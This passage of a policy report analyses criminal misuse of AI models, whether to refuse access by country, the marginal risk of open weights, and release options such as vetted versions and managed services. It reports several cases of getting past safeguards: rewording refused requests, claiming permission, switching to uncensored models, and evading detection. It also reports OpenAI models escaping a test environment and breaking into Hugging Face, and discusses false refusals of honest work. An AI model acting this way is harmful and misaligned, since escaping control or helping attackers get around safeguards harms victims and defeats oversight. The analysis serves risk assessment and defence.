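OpenAI describes such cases in its reports on accounts it has banned. *Scam operations* (2025) covers networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. Most of them added AI to frauds they already knew how to run, using ChatGPT mainly to translate, write messages and produce social media content. A scam centre in Myanmar also used it to organise work schedules and assign dormitory beds, and some of its staff asked ChatGPT about the criminal penalties for online scams.

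OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a more elaborate case. A network that very likely operated from Cambodia set up a fake dating agency, "Klub Romantis", to defraud men in Indonesia. Its social media advertisements targeted men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements led to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men on to Telegram. There, human operators using ChatGPT persuaded them to pay for increasingly expensive "tasks". Finally, the operators collected a large, made-up fee and blocked the victim. The scammers' messages suggest that they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this.

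ChatGPT also translated between the Chinese-speaking supervisors and the Indonesian-speaking staff. Here the model probably contributed mainly to *M* and *k*, since it let people who didn't share a language run a fraud together and kept many conversations going at once. It is harder to tell whether each Indonesian target was also more likely to pay.

| Fraud | Probably run from | Targets | Action that OpenAI reported |
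|---|---|---|---|
| Dating agency | Cambodia | Men in Indonesia | OpenAI closed the accounts |
| Law firms offering to recover stolen money | Cambodia | Earlier fraud victims, apparently American | OpenAI closed the accounts and the FBI warned the public |
| Investment firm | Nigeria | Wealthy people in Latin America | OpenAI closed the accounts |
| Investment chat groups | Cambodia | Owners of US phone numbers | OpenAI closed the accounts and WhatsApp closed the groups |

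In every row, the offenders and victims were in different countries, and American companies closed the accounts and the groups. Police in Cambodia could have arrested the people behind Klub Romantis. Indonesian banks could have frozen payments, and the social media company could have removed the advertisements. Even a strong Indonesian police force could have done little about the offenders without help from Cambodia. OpenAI mentions no arrests in these cases.

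Arrests may also reach the wrong people. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network around the Cambodian city of Poipet that OpenAI investigated after a tip from WhatsApp. Some users kept records of workers' debts and fines, and some conversations referred to detention and escape attempts, which suggests that traffickers were holding part of the workforce. The threat of prison will hardly deter workers who cannot leave. INTERPOL (2026) reported that police regularly shut down scam centres but that the criminals who run them remain hard to identify. When a raid removes the workers but leaves the managers, *k* may fall for a few months and then recover.

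### From weak policing to refusing access

Accounts in a country where the police seldom stop fraud carry more expected harm, as the two invented countries showed. Whether a developer should refuse those accounts depends on how many of the users are offenders and how many offenders a refusal would keep out.

Let *q* be the share of accounts that belong to offenders, *h* the extra harm that each offender does in a year, *w* the share of offenders whom a refusal would stop, and *g* the yearly benefit to an honest user. Refusing the whole country does more good than harm only if

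$$q \times w \times h > (1 - q) \times g$$

In the invented countries, *h* was $120 with good police and about $430 with weak police. If refusal stops half the fraudsters and an honest user gains $50 a year from access, then with good police refusal does more good than harm only when more than 45% of accounts belong to fraudsters. With weak police the threshold drops to 19%, but it is hard to believe that a fifth of the ChatGPT users in any country are fraudsters.

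The result changes when the model offers something much more dangerous. If each success cost $1 million instead of $5,000, the threshold would be about one account in 240 in the well-policed country and one in 850 in the other. A developer that didn't know its users would have good reason to withhold that capability in both. This is an argument for refusing by capability, and for vetting the people who need it. (An honest security engineer would also gain far more than $50 from such a capability, so it is an argument for finding those people.)

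The figure of one half for *w* is probably generous. OpenAI does not allow access from China, yet OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of users, probably in China, who got in through virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location. They were running propaganda rather than scams, but scam centres can use VPNs too. We can't infer from these cases how many people the block kept out, because OpenAI sees only those who got past it. Still, organised offenders are the most able to get around a block, while ordinary users will often give up. Offenders can also work through a partner in a permitted country or move there, and some use open-weight models, which no provider can refuse them.

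Refusing access to a country with weak police also makes no sense when it is the victims who live there. In June 2025 OpenAI (2025) reported that a network probably based in Cambodia was writing fake job offers in Swahili and Kinyarwanda, among other languages. Closing accounts in East Africa because of weak policing there would not stop this network, and it would take ChatGPT away from the people receiving the messages, some of whom could have used it to check them. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others used it to commit them. This is a company's estimate about its own product, and it counts uses rather than money saved or stolen. But even if the ratio were one to one, a blanket refusal would remove a defence against scams as well as a tool for committing them.

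A provider's own bans are a more precise substitute for the police because they apply to people who have misused the model, but their effect is temporary. OpenAI reports that large scam centres typically respond to a ban by starting again with small changes. One Cambodian operation told the model to leave out em dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing. Another operation, whose groups WhatsApp had closed, told its targets that a competitor had made false reports.

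A ban mostly delays an offender, who can open another account, so its value depends on how quickly the provider notices the new one. That takes people and software that can recognise fraud in the offender's language. If a provider's monitoring is weaker in Kinyarwanda than in English, Kinyarwanda speakers who get little help from the police also get less help from the provider. Developers would do better to use information about weak policing to direct their safeguards than to refuse access. They could put more monitoring into the languages of poorly protected victims, and make banned accounts slower and more expensive to replace where offenders face little risk from the police.

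### Slow recovery

None of this answers a stronger argument for caution, which is that poorer countries may be less able to recover from an attack. The usual reply to fears about powerful open models is that capabilities will spread anyway, so societies should build resilience, meaning the ability to block attacks and repair the damage. Seger and colleagues relied partly on resilience when they expected some withheld models to become safe to publish later. But resilience depends on engineers, reporting systems, working hospitals, and officials who can get a quick answer from a technology company. Rich countries may build these up in a few years while poorer ones do not, so a model that is safe enough for rich countries may do serious damage in poorer ones.

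Slow recovery raises *L* in the formula. Suppose an attack on a payment system costs a country's businesses $1 million for each day of disruption. The same attack causes a loss of $3 million if engineers restore the system in three days and $30 million if they need thirty.

INTERPOL's survey gives some reason to think recovery is slow in much of Africa. Two thirds of agencies reported that victims of ransomware (software that locks files until the owner pays) could not recover their files. Banks that spot a suspicious transfer often need a court order to freeze the account, which can take weeks or months. INTERPOL also cites an attack on Nigeria's customs service in August 2025 that stopped cargo clearance at the main ports and caused an estimated $18 million in storage fees. But backup procedures restored service after a suspected ransomware attack on Uganda's electricity transmission company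 the same month.

Yearly estimates also leave out long-term harm. People who lose money to fraud each time they try a digital bank may go back to cash, and then nobody builds digital banking services. The country eventually has to buy a finished system from abroad and never develops the skills to run its own.

This argument may be overstated, because protections that consist of code or a written procedure spread too. Airports around the world copied new security procedures after the attacks of September 2001, and a small country can buy security software or use a free patch without inventing either. Trained investigators and spare transformers spread less easily. "Developing countries" is also too broad a category, since India can adapt in ways that the Democratic Republic of Congo cannot.

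Countries with little digital infrastructure may also have less to attack. South Africa, which has some of the continent's best connections and most developed regulation, accounted for 92% of the African ransomware detections that the security company TrendAI passed to INTERPOL. Part of that share must reflect where companies install TrendAI's software, and INTERPOL suspects that low ransomware numbers in Central Africa are due to underreporting. But South Africa's share also suggests that attackers go where there are valuable systems, not simply where the police are weakest.

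The argument from slow recovery applies to capabilities that could cause widespread damage, and most of all to published weights, which reach every country on the same day. It gives a developer no reason to refuse an account to a teacher in Lusaka, whose account doesn't affect how fast Zambia's engineers can restore a payment system. A country's exposure also grows as it moves its payments and power grid online. A model that could do little damage there this year might do much more in five years, when anyone who kept a copy of the weights could still use them.

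## What the recorded misuse of open models shows

Most of the numbers in those estimates were invented, but the history of models that anyone can already download gives a way to check them. Criminals have had capable open-weight models for years, and security companies, charities and AI developers have recorded some of what they did. It is hard to tell which crimes depended on an open model.

### The marginal-risk method

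Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a method for this. They measure the marginal risk of open models against both closed models and older technologies such as web search. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the method's six steps. Applied to fake invoices, they might go like this:

1. Name the threat. Criminals use an open-weight model to write fake invoices and send them to small companies.
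2. Estimate the existing risk. Companies received fake invoices long before open models existed, and paid some of them.
3. Describe the existing defences. Spam filters stop some messages, accountants phone the supplier, and banks freeze some payments.
4. Give evidence of the added risk. Somebody has to show that companies pay more fake invoices, or that criminals send more of them, because the open model exists.
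5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against the added risk. If staff confirm every change of bank details by phone, well-written invoices fail as often as clumsy ones.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for instance about whether the criminals would have used a closed model instead.

Kapoor and colleagues reviewed earlier studies of seven kinds of misuse, including scams, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that most did not clearly assess the marginal risk. The studies covered different steps in assessing risk and made different assumptions, which helps explain why the debate about open models had been so bitter. Kapoor and colleagues called the evidence insufficient, which is a weaker claim than calling the risk small. They wrote in February 2024, so their assessment of the evidence is now much more dated than their method.

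How much harm an open model adds depends heavily on what would have happened without it. In the earlier invoice example, each fraudster stole $250 a year without a model and $750 with one, so 100 fraudsters with a model stole $75,000. Suppose that only closed models exist and that their providers lock out 20 of the 100 for the whole year. The total falls to $65,000. If someone then publishes an equally good open model, the 20 can use it instead, which adds $10,000 of harm. If the providers had locked out 90 fraudsters, the total would have been $30,000, and the open model would have added $45,000.

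The harm that open weights add depends on how well closed providers police their own services. When closed safeguards are poor, an open model looks almost harmless by comparison, and it looks worse as they improve, even though the open model hasn't changed. Measuring added harm this way can also hide a slow build-up. Ten releases may together add a great deal even if each adds little to what the previous one allowed, so it matters whether the baseline is last month's models or a world without them.

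The answer at the step about new defences also varies by country. A phone call to a supplier costs about the same in Lagos and London, but freezing a payment requires a bank and a court that act quickly.

Because developers lose control of published weights, a criminal might benefit from lower costs, secrecy, and the ability to remove the safeguards.

### Models left open to strangers

Ollama is a free program for running open-weight models on one's own computer. By default, only that computer can reach the model. In *Silent Brothers*, the security company SentinelOne describes a search it made with Censys, which maps devices on the internet, for computers running Ollama that outsiders could reach. In 293 days of scanning, they found 175,108 such computers in 130 countries. They saw 36% of these only once, while about 23,000 that stayed online produced most of the observations.

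At least 201 computers, or about one in 870, ran the model under a standard set of instructions that removed its safety rules. The count is a minimum because the researchers could read only some of the instructions. Aaj News' *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*, which carries a Reuters report on the study, says that they could read them for about a quarter of the models and judged that 7.5% of those could enable harmful activity, which is just under 2% of all the models observed.

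Neither figure is a count of crimes. Someone who removes a model's safety rules may want to run a scam, write violent fiction or test the model's limits, and a scan cannot show which. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne told Reuters that some of the use was legitimate and "some obviously criminal", but the study does not quantify either.

*Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws*, an AI-written entry in the OECD's incident database, overstates the finding. It describes the study as showing thousands of models "being exploited by hackers for criminal activities". The OECD warns readers not to treat such entries as its official view. Anyone who measures the misuse of open models by counting entries in that database will count a survey of badly configured computers as a case of criminal misuse.

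SentinelOne worries that outsiders will use these computers to produce spam, propaganda and phishing messages, which trick people into handing over passwords or money, while the owners pay for the electricity. Criminals have sent spam from other people's computers for decades, but open models also let them generate text there for free, without an AI company watching. The most common models were small, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, which is probably enough to write a phishing message but too little for serious hacking. Nearly half of the computers had models that could also operate other software. This mainly endangers the owners, since a stranger might get the model to hand over their files.

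Owners can fix the problem by closing the opening, but someone has to find them first. SentinelOne could not classify the networks of nearly a fifth of the computers. A cloud company can switch off a customer's exposed machine, but no company can do that to a computer in someone's home.

### Sexual images of children

The strongest evidence that open weights have caused extra harm concerns sexual images of children. *Harm without limits* (2026) reports the findings of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity whose analysts may legally view such material to get it removed. In 2025 they assessed 8,029 AI-made images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse. The number of AI-made videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. Of these 3,443, 65% fell into the most extreme category, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos the charity saw.

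The total grew far less than the number of videos. The Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) puts the rise at 14%, which implies about 7,000 items in 2024. If the totals for both years include the videos, the number of still images fell by about a third. Yet reports containing realistic AI material rose from 193 to 491, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). These figures depend on what people reported and what analysts found, so they are weak evidence of how much material exists, but they are good evidence of a move from pictures to video.

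The 8,029 items include material from any kind of model, so the evidence about open models comes from what analysts saw on offenders' forums. The charity concludes that open-source systems remain the "tool of choice" for these offenders. Some forums warn members against commercial cloud services, or ban members who use them, because the provider might identify the user. Offenders also retrain open models on images of real victims. On one forum in December 2025, analysts found 202 specialised models, some of which reproduced the likenesses of children whose abuse was already on record.

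The most difficult step of the method is working out what an offender would have done without an open model. Investigators usually have to guess, but this evidence helps because the offenders tell one another to avoid monitored services. Without open models, many of them would have had to risk detection or give up. Open weights let them work in secret and retrain a model on illegal images.

New defences rely largely on criminal law. When the charity published its report in March 2026, a British bill to criminalise possessing or supplying a model built for this purpose was close to passing. The United States had no federal law aimed at such models, and the EU was still negotiating one. A company that hosts an image generator can block requests for such images in every country at once, but police must enforce these laws against one offender at a time, so the laws will do least where cybercrime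 units are smallest.

Hosted services have contributed too. The charity says that some companies launched AI tools without adequate safeguards, and its analysts found abuse images on chatbot websites. According to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*, under-18s in the UK made 420 reports in the first half of 2026 about sexual images of themselves that they believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Not all of these fakes involved AI, and a child who reports one that did has no way of knowing whether an open or a closed model made it.

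### DeepSeek, Qwen and fraud

Warnings about criminal use of open-weight models often mention DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese model families. The public evidence about them consists mainly of test results and forum discussions. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) cites a multiple-choice test in which DeepSeek-R1 correctly answered more than 90% of questions about offensive hacking. The test measured the model's knowledge, but not whether the model could help an attacker break into a system.

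Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) reports that users of criminal forums recommend open-weight Chinese models. One user advised others to run models on their own machines to avoid monitoring, while another argued that commercial models worked well and that their restrictions were easy to remove. In SentinelOne's scan, Qwen2 was the second most common model family, after Meta's Llama, but that mostly reflects Qwen's general popularity. None of this identifies a specific crime committed with DeepSeek or Qwen.

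The clearest case of fraud with open weights involves EvilTokens, a kit that its makers sell to other criminals. Buyers trick employees into giving up access to their email, and two Llama models in the kit then search the stolen messages for payment details and draft requests for money in the victim's style. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini translates stolen emails for buyers who cannot read them. According to Check Point Research, the makers used the smaller Llama model because it was cheap, and they kept the riskiest writing away from OpenAI's more closely monitored service. After Sekoia, another security company, exposed the kit, the makers stayed in business and added features.

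Open weights gave EvilTokens a lower price and less supervision, but not complete secrecy. Its makers rented the Llama models from Groq, a cloud company that could, in principle, detect the abuse and close the account. Kapoor and colleagues note that developers may be able to arrange some monitoring with companies that host their open models. Like the clinic in Uganda, many criminals will need such a host because they cannot afford the chips. Rules for hosting companies could therefore address some of the misuse that developers can no longer see once they publish the weights.

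### JadePuffer

*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes what the security company Sysdig considers the first documented ransomware attack carried out from start to finish by an AI agent. The agent broke into an exposed server through a known flaw and moved on to a company's live database. There it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. When a login failed, the agent found the cause and fixed it in 31 seconds. It never saved the encryption key, so the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026), published later in July, reports that the same operator returned with ransomware designed to destroy AI models.

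Sysdig could not see how the operator had set up the agent, and Clark does not name the model behind it. Nobody has shown that an open model was involved, so the attack does not count as misuse of open weights. The agent also searched for access keys to AI services, including Anthropic's, OpenAI's and DeepSeek's. Clark notes that an attacker who runs an agent on stolen accounts pays almost nothing, which would be true whether the model was open or closed.

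Other specialists doubt that the attack was as automatic as Sysdig suggests. In Expel's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026), Aaron Walton, an analyst at another security company, says that a person still directed the agent and looked distinctly unskilled. Walton also told Axios, for *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*, that the model may have made up the bitcoin address in the ransom note.

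### Crimes with closed models

In most of the well-documented hacking cases, the attackers used closed models. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker who used Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. Researchers at the security group OALABS had obtained a copy of his files.

Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) stresses how little the attacker had to know. He often typed vague requests, and the AI agent worked out the technical steps. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one rule violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he reworded the request and continued.

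Open weights did not contribute to this crime. Uren thinks the same hacker could now do as well with Qwen 3.6 on his own hardware, but gives no test results to support this. The hacker would also need a suitable computer, which most African data scientists lack. Walton told Axios that hackers are still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT because open models demand more expertise and computing power. If that is right, open weights currently help organised groups more than they help beginners, who are better served by polished commercial products.

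In a larger case described by Check Point Research, one person broke into nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026 using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and analysed the stolen data with GPT-4.1. Claude refused at first, but the attacker found a way around the refusals that worked for the rest of the campaign. In September 2025, Anthropic itself caught a group that had used Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic believes the group worked for the Chinese state.

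Criminals can also use a closed model at low cost and with some secrecy by stealing somebody's account. Check Point Research describes an operation called Bissa Scanner, which had broken into more than 900 systems and deliberately collected customers' access keys for AI services. Requests made with a stolen key appear to the provider under the customer's name, and the customer gets the bill. The provider can still block the requests or cancel the key.

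*Keep going bro, you've got this*, by Cisco's security research group Talos, examined logs that criminals had accidentally left exposed. It found that safeguards gave little protection and that many users got past them simply by claiming to have permission. The results still depended on skill, with experts building effective tools and beginners producing limited ones that they could not improve.

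Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reported from the same Talos study that hackers of all skill levels used mostly closed models. That result is partly due to the evidence Talos used, which was the logs that tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini leave on a computer. Criminals who ran downloaded models with other software were less likely to appear in the sample.

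In one of the Talos cases, the same person tried the same task with two models, which comes close to an experiment. A Spanish-speaking attacker was looking for weaknesses in small apps inside the messaging service Telegram. A closed model refused to help, and the attacker spent a lot of time trying to persuade it before switching to an uncensored one, which did the work quickly. The attacker's agent copied data on more than 1,300 users from at least one app. "Uncensored" usually means an open-weight model without its safeguards, although criminals also sell access to such models. This attacker is like one of the fraudsters whom the provider locks out in the invoice example. The closed model's safeguard worked, but the attacker got around it by switching models.

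Refusals also push honest users towards open models. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Uren (2026) reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, their safeguards blocked the work because the evidence contained real attack code. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own hardware, and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. The marginal-risk method measures harm and leaves out this kind of benefit, which a developer has to count among the losses from excluding users.

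| Case | Model | How it came to light | What open weights added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed computers | Most often Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 | SentinelOne and Censys scanned the internet | Free use of other people's machines, with no count of crimes |
| Sexual images of children | Mainly open image models | Internet Watch Foundation analysts monitored forums | Secrecy, no safeguards, retraining |
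| EvilTokens | Rented Llama models and GPT-4o mini | Security companies studied the kit | Lower cost, less monitoring |
| Telegram apps | A model that refused, then an uncensored one | Cisco Talos found the attacker's files | Removal of safeguards, if the uncensored model was open |
| JadePuffer | Unknown | Sysdig captured the agent's commands | Unknown |
| 14 companies | Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | OALABS got the attacker's files | Nothing |
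| Mexican agencies | Claude Code and GPT-4.1 | Researchers recovered data from the attacker's servers | Nothing |
| Espionage campaign | Claude Code | Anthropic noticed it on its own service | Nothing |

### Why the record is thin

Check Point Research notes that every operation in its digest came to light because the attacker made a mistake or an AI company spotted the activity on its own service. The victims' own defences exposed none of them. A careful criminal with a downloaded model avoids both kinds of discovery. De Gregorio adds that attacks are hard to trace to a particular open model, because users can disable watermarks (hidden marks in a model's output) and need not keep records of their activity.

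A difference in discovery rates could distort the comparison badly. If investigators discovered one in five crimes committed with closed models but only one in fifty committed with downloaded ones, a record of nine closed cases for each open one would correspond to 45 actual crimes with closed models for every 50 with open ones. Nobody knows the real discovery rates. The record is good evidence that the safeguards on closed models often fail, because it documents those failures directly, but it is much weaker evidence that criminals seldom use open models.

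The crimes in the table mostly involved models from 2025 or earlier, and open models have improved since. In July 2026, an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 third among all models, and Moonshot planned to publish the weights on 27 July. A criminal who once needed a closed model may no longer need one. If providers of closed models also get better at refusing criminals, open weights will add more harm than they did in these cases.

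The people who publish the evidence have commercial interests. Sysdig sells tools that detect attacks as they happen, and Clark's advice to readers includes using such tools. SentinelOne and Check Point also sell security products. This doesn't make their findings false, and Clark was open about what Sysdig could not see. But a security company has more reason to publish the first attack of its kind than a routine fraud in which AI made no difference, so the published cases probably overstate how much AI changes a typical crime.

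AI companies that sell closed models have a commercial interest in restricting open models, which undercut their prices. Uren cites an Axios source close to the Trump administration who said that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. These companies' warnings about open models therefore deserve more scrutiny than their reports on the abuse of their own services, which are more credible because publishing them goes against the companies' commercial interest.

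Victims in poor countries are the least likely to appear in these records. Security companies mostly study their customers' networks and the servers that attackers leave exposed. The British charity depends on reports from the public and on its analysts' searches. In Africa most victims of cybercrime never go to the police, which makes INTERPOL's loss figures uncertain, and few forensic units there would recognise a model's output. If a trader in Kampala loses her savings to a message in Luganda that someone wrote with a model on a laptop, the police will probably have no record of it, and a developer that counts published cases will miss it.

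## Choosing the form of release

A developer can often reduce the harm from both exclusion and misuse by changing what it shares. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, describe a release as a set of choices about which parts of a model to share (such as its outputs or weights), what people may do with each part, and which groups may do it. A public chat page only lets people send requests and see outputs. Publishing the weights lets anyone use the model however they like, and cannot be undone. Other designs give some people more access than others, or give people the results of the model's work without access to the model.

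### Hosted access with safeguards

A developer that hosts its model can guard against misuse with refusals, account closures and filters, which are smaller programs that check requests and answers. The crimes committed with Claude and ChatGPT show that people often get past these safeguards. But when a developer discovers a new trick, it can update the filter for every user the same day.

Hosting is cheap for lower-resource users because many customers share the same chips. The Ugandan clinic's workload cost between $16 and $540 a year. But the clinic needs a working connection for every request and a payment card that a foreign company accepts, and it has to send patients' details abroad. It can also lose the model overnight, as every customer of Fable 5 did in June 2026.

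Users also depend on the developer for how well a model handles their language. Kembery and colleagues point out that limits on retraining may fall hardest on people whose languages the model handles poorly, because they would need retraining to improve it. They suggest that developers consider offering retraining as a hosted service. The user uploads examples, the developer retrains a private copy of the model on its own servers, and the user sends requests to that copy, which the developer can still switch off.

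Developers limit retraining because it can also weaken a model's refusals. A company can inspect the uploaded examples for signs of this problem, but that is harder when none of its staff can read the language. A cautious company might therefore restrict retraining most in the languages where it is most needed. Paying a few fluent reviewers to check the examples would be better.

### One model in two versions

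A developer can also offer the same model in two versions, a public one with strict safeguards and a fuller one for vetted users. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, and Fable is the public version.

A filter checks each request to the public version for dangerous subjects such as hacking. The service blocks flagged requests or passes them to a weaker model, and the full model answers the rest. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that Fable 5, the first public version, sent some high-risk questions about cybersecurity and biology to the older Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI used a similar system, with a less restricted version of GPT-5.5 for vetted defenders.

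Releasing a public version with safeguards deprives the public of much less than withholding the whole model. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2, the public version, scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, according to Anthropic's page on Mythos 5.2. The 0.7-point difference comes from tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. Among its newest models, Anthropic listed hacking test results only for Mythos, including 89.6% on rediscovering known software flaws. A small bank can't tell from these scores how much weaker Fable would be at checking the bank's software.

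Unlike a less capable model, the public version still has the dangerous skill, and only the safeguards keep people from using it. Someone who gets around Fable's filters gains some or all of Mythos's capabilities, and someone who steals the weights gains all of them.

Vetted users also give up some privacy. Anthropic keeps requests to Mythos for 30 days by default so that it can monitor them. It is introducing a system that monitors records stored in the customer's own infrastructure. In the meantime, some vetted security customers who already had zero-retention agreements can keep them. Large organisations are the most likely to have such infrastructure or agreements, so a small bank will probably have to accept the default.

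### False refusals and who bears them

A false refusal happens when a safeguard stops an honest request, such as a bank's request to scan its own payment system. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was deliberately cautious when it launched Fable 5, so some legitimate security work might also go to the weaker model.

Even an accurate filter can block many honest requests when few requests come from attackers. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests about hacking each day, 100 of them from attackers. A filter that stops 90% of the attackers' requests and 5% of the honest ones blocks 90 attackers' requests and 495 honest ones, more than five honest requests for each harmful one. If the developer loosens the filter until it stops only 1% of honest requests, it blocks 99 of them, but it may then catch only 60 of the attackers' requests.

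Vetting lets the developer keep the strict filter and exempt people it trusts. If vetted professionals send four fifths of the honest requests, the number of false refusals falls from 495 to 99, but unvetted users still have 5% of their requests refused. These users include students, volunteers who maintain free software, and the only computer specialist at a small bank. Because the biggest customers no longer experience the problem, the developer may also hear fewer complaints about it.

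Some users can work around a refusal. After its break-in, Hugging Face did so by running an open-weight model on its own hardware. A small hospital with the same evidence but no such hardware would have had to wait or pay a specialist.

Passing a request to a weaker model is better for the user than blocking it, provided the user knows about the switch. A software maintainer who gets a clean report from the weaker model and thinks it came from the stronger one may stop looking for flaws that an attacker can find, so the service should show which model answered. Developers should also measure false refusals separately by language and type of customer, because a filter that works well in English may make more mistakes in Swahili, and an overall average would hide this.

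### Managed services

In a managed service, vetted staff run the model and the client receives only the results. The regional bank would send its payment software to a security firm, whose analysts would use a strong model to look for flaws, discard false alarms and test repairs. The bank would get a repaired program and a short report without having an account with the AI developer.

Many of the organisations that a developer turns away have nobody who could act on a list of flaws, so access alone wouldn't be enough for them. Working through a security firm solves this problem and shortens vetting, because the developer checks one firm instead of hundreds of banks.

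Claude Security, an Anthropic product that now runs on Mythos 5.2, is a step toward a managed service because customers buy a security product with the model inside it. In a full managed service, people would also check the results.

The main drawback is that skilled analysts' time limits how many banks the service can help. Suppose an analyst can handle two banks a week, or 100 a year, and costs $150,000 a year. Each bank's share would be $1,500 plus the cost of running the model, much less than the cost of hiring its own analyst. But serving 10,000 banks would take 100 analysts a year, and the last banks would wait that long for help. The service could reach more people by starting with vendors that supply many banks and maintainers of widely used free software.

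Attackers could try to use a managed service too, by submitting someone else's program and asking for its flaws. The staff therefore have to check that the client owns the software. If the code is public, they can send the results only to its maintainers. The firm also ends up holding a list of unrepaired flaws in many banks' software, which would be valuable to thieves. A managed service suits occasional jobs that are both difficult and risky, so it wouldn't help a clinic that wants a leaflet translated in ten seconds.

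### Downloadable weights

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists five properties, taken from Kapoor and colleagues, that distinguish open-weight models from closed ones. Open weights give more people access, and users can customise them more and run them locally. The developer cannot withdraw access or monitor use. Each property helps people with a poor connection or no payment card, but also makes misuse harder to prevent.

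*Broader access* means that people don't need an account, a payment card or an address in an approved country. This helps clinics in places where the developer doesn't sell its products, but also fraudsters whose accounts the developer has closed.

*Customisation* let Sunbird AI build a model for Ugandan languages from Qwen without asking Alibaba to do it. The same freedom lets users remove a model's refusals, and lets sex offenders retrain image models on pictures of real children.

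*Running a model locally* keeps it working when the connection fails and keeps patients' records in the building. It also keeps an offender's requests on the offender's own computer. But a clinic can run only small models this way. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the download page for a Chinese model published in November 2026, gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the file is about 2.8 terabytes. Downloading it at 10 megabits per second would take 26 days without a break, and a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory could hold less than 1% of it. For the model's predecessor, which is the same size, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists one compatible Dell machine, a server with Nvidia's B300 chips.

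A developer cannot recall a published model, which protects honest users if the developer or a government changes its mind. The American order that shut off Fable 5 could not have deleted a model from a laptop in Kampala. But if researchers discover after publication that a model gives useful help with a biological weapon, nobody can delete the copies already downloaded. The developer cannot correct old copies that give dangerous medical advice either. Kembery and colleagues emphasise that one bad decision to publish can create risks in every country indefinitely.

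*No monitoring* means that no company reads the nurse's notes or the offender's. As a result, governments and developers know less about who uses the model and for what. Kembery and colleagues call this a paradox, since openness about the model can reduce openness about its use. The lack of monitoring affects honest users too. If a model often mistranslates doses into Luganda, a company hosting it could notice the pattern from complaints, whereas each clinic running its own copy may think the error it found was the only one.

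People without expensive chips have to rent the largest models from a hosting company. They still benefit from broader access, because several companies may host the same weights and compete on price, and a clinic that loses one host can move to another. But they need an internet connection and usually a payment card, and the host can see their requests. A rich criminal group that buys its own chips gets all five properties. Publishing an enormous model therefore helps poor users less than it seems to. They gain more from a small model that runs on a laptop or phone, which usually also carries less risk.

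### Weights trained without dangerous material

Since people who download a model's weights can remove its refusals, a developer that wants to publish weights can instead try to leave a dangerous skill out of the model. In October 2026 Moonshot AI tried to leave hacking skills out of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more post-training, the stage in which a developer shapes a model that has already learned from a huge amount of text. Customers could use it immediately through Moonshot's own service, and the company promised to release the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the next day that they were on Hugging Face.

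According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training grew. It traced this to security-related text in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where the model is rewarded for completing tasks successfully. Moonshot removed the security material from both and kept the general coding tasks.

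Moonshot then measured the effect with a test based on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). For each flaw, the model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, with the program's usual protections switched on. To succeed, it had to make the program run code of the attacker's choice within three attempts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results alongside those of two other open models.

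| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as published | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

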